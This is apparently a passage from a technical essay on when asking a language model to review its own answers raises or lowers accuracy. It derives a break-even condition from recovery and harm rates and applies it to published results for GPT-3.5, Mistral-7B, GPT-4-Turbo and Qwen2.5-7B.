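Judging a prompt by its effects avoids arguments about its wording, but "equal harm and recovery" has more than one meaning. If it means equal numbers of harmful and helpful flips, a neutral prompt leaves accuracy unchanged. In the 200-question CommonSenseQA run, GPT-4-Turbo spoiled 16 answers and corrected 16 after being told to "find problems", so by this standard that prompt counts as neutral even though it presupposes an error. The "verify whether" prompt does not, because with it the model corrected seven answers and spoiled none.

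A review prompt could be called neutral if it leads a model to change its right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrects its wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, every change to a wrong answer corrects it, so equal rates mean that the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Pure compliance is expected to produce this pattern, so equal rates are not a goal for a review prompt.

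Another standard, from signal detection theory, is a criterion of zero, at which the model is as likely to object to a right answer as to miss a wrong one. Meeting this standard would lower accuracy. With the balanced prompt on MMLU, Llama-3's sensitivity was about 0.87, so at a criterion of zero it would object to 33% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. If half of its objections to wrong answers led to the right one, as happened when it checked for mistakes, accuracy would fall by about nine points from 64.1%.

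The prompts that researchers call neutral or unbiased may do relatively well because they favour keeping the first answer, and most first answers in these experiments were right.

### The break-even point

Whether a review pays depends on how often the model is right to begin with, and the accuracy identity gives the exact condition. With initial accuracy a, recovery rate r and harm rate h, accuracy changes by (1 − a) × r − a × h. A review raises accuracy when

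(1 − a) × r > a × h

Adding a × r to both sides gives r > a × (r + h), and dividing by r + h gives

**a < r / (r + h)**

A review raises accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is below the *break-even point*. This is the rate at which the model corrects wrong answers, divided by the sum of that rate and the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. If a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right ones, the break-even point is 30/40, or 75%. If the two rates are equal, the break-even point is 50%, so the review helps only a model that is wrong more than half the time.

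The counts that Dancheng Liu and colleagues published for CommonSenseQA give the break-even points in the table, in per cent.

| Model | Initial accuracy | "Find problems" | "Is it correct?" | "Verify whether" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76 | 40 | 47 | 77 |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 72 | 95 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 81 | 81 | 97 | 100 |

With the "find problems" prompt, GPT-3.5 corrected 32 of its 294 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 10.9%, and changed 149 of its 927 right answers to wrong ones, a harm rate of 16.1%. At those rates, review breaks even when initial accuracy is 10.9/27.0, or 40%. GPT-3.5 started at 76%, so it lost almost ten points. Mistral started below its break-even point and gained 0.8 points.

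GPT-4-Turbo's break-even point equals its initial accuracy because its harmful and helpful flips cancelled out in those 200 questions. This conflicts with the result on the full set, where the model lost more than ten points, but Dancheng Liu and colleagues give no counts for that set. If the recovery rate there was also 42%, the harm rate must have been about 21%, which puts the break-even point near 67%.

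The break-even point doesn't measure how much a review gains, because it depends only on the ratio of recovery to harm. Mistral's was 95% after "Is it correct?", but out of 1,221 answers the model corrected nine and made one correct answer wrong. The high figures in the table are also based on very few harmful flips, so one or two more would lower them noticeably.

### When presupposing an error makes sense

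An error-presupposing prompt is worth considering when a model's initial accuracy is well below the break-even point for that prompt and type of task. Someone has to measure that point on questions with known answers, because it doesn't carry over between tasks. With the prompt "find problems", GPT-3.5's break-even point was 40% on CommonSenseQA and 87% on GSM8K. Its initial accuracy on GSM8K was 78%, and the review helped slightly.

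A review prompt that improves on the first answers may still do worse than a milder prompt. The same inequality compares two prompts if r is the extra share of wrong answers that the stronger one corrects and h is the extra share of right answers that it spoils. For Mistral on CommonSenseQA, moving from "verify whether" to "find problems" gives a break-even accuracy of about 68%. The model's accuracy was just below that, at 66%, and the stronger prompt got two more questions right.

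The condition also changes when the two kinds of flip have different costs. Zhang includes a weight, λ, for the cost of spoiling a right answer relative to the benefit of repairing a wrong one, although the experiments use only λ = 1. With that weight, and ignoring the cost of running the model again, the condition becomes

**a < r / (r + λ × h)**

If spoiling a correct answer does twice as much harm as repairing a wrong one does good, Mistral's break-even point for "find problems" falls from 72% to 56%, and the review does more harm than good. GPT-3.5 spoiled 149 answers on CommonSenseQA and repaired 32, so the prompt would help overall only if a repair did nearly five times as much good as a spoiled answer did harm. That could be true of a first screening for dangerous mistakes, where a person looks at every objection.

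Another way to meet the condition is to review only the answers that are likely to be wrong, since their initial accuracy is lower. Zhang trained classifiers to select them, using signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. Qwen2.5-7B's initial accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8%. It fell to 72.3% when the model revised every answer and rose to 86.0% when a classifier chose which answers to revise.

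Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because the records don't confirm that every run used separate data for tuning and testing. Even the policy that looked best for each model and task scored below the first answers in 10 of 82 cases. The classifiers were also used with ordinary revision prompts, and a prompt that presupposes an error might spoil more of the correct answers that the classifiers let through to revision.

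A strong prompt is much safer if a program's tests or a person can reliably reject false objections before they change the answer. The harm rate then falls towards zero and the break-even point rises towards 100%. Excess objections take time to check but don't make the answers less accurate. Without such a check, a prompt that lets the model keep its answer is the safer default for a model that is usually right.

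Presupposing an error is easiest to justify when the answer is known to be wrong, for example because a program has failed a test. The presupposition is then true, and the model has no correct answer to abandon. Even so, naming the fault helps. When Lee and colleagues told models which criteria their answers had failed, the share of problems on which Claude Opus 4.1 met every criterion rose from 18.7% to 98.4% within five turns.
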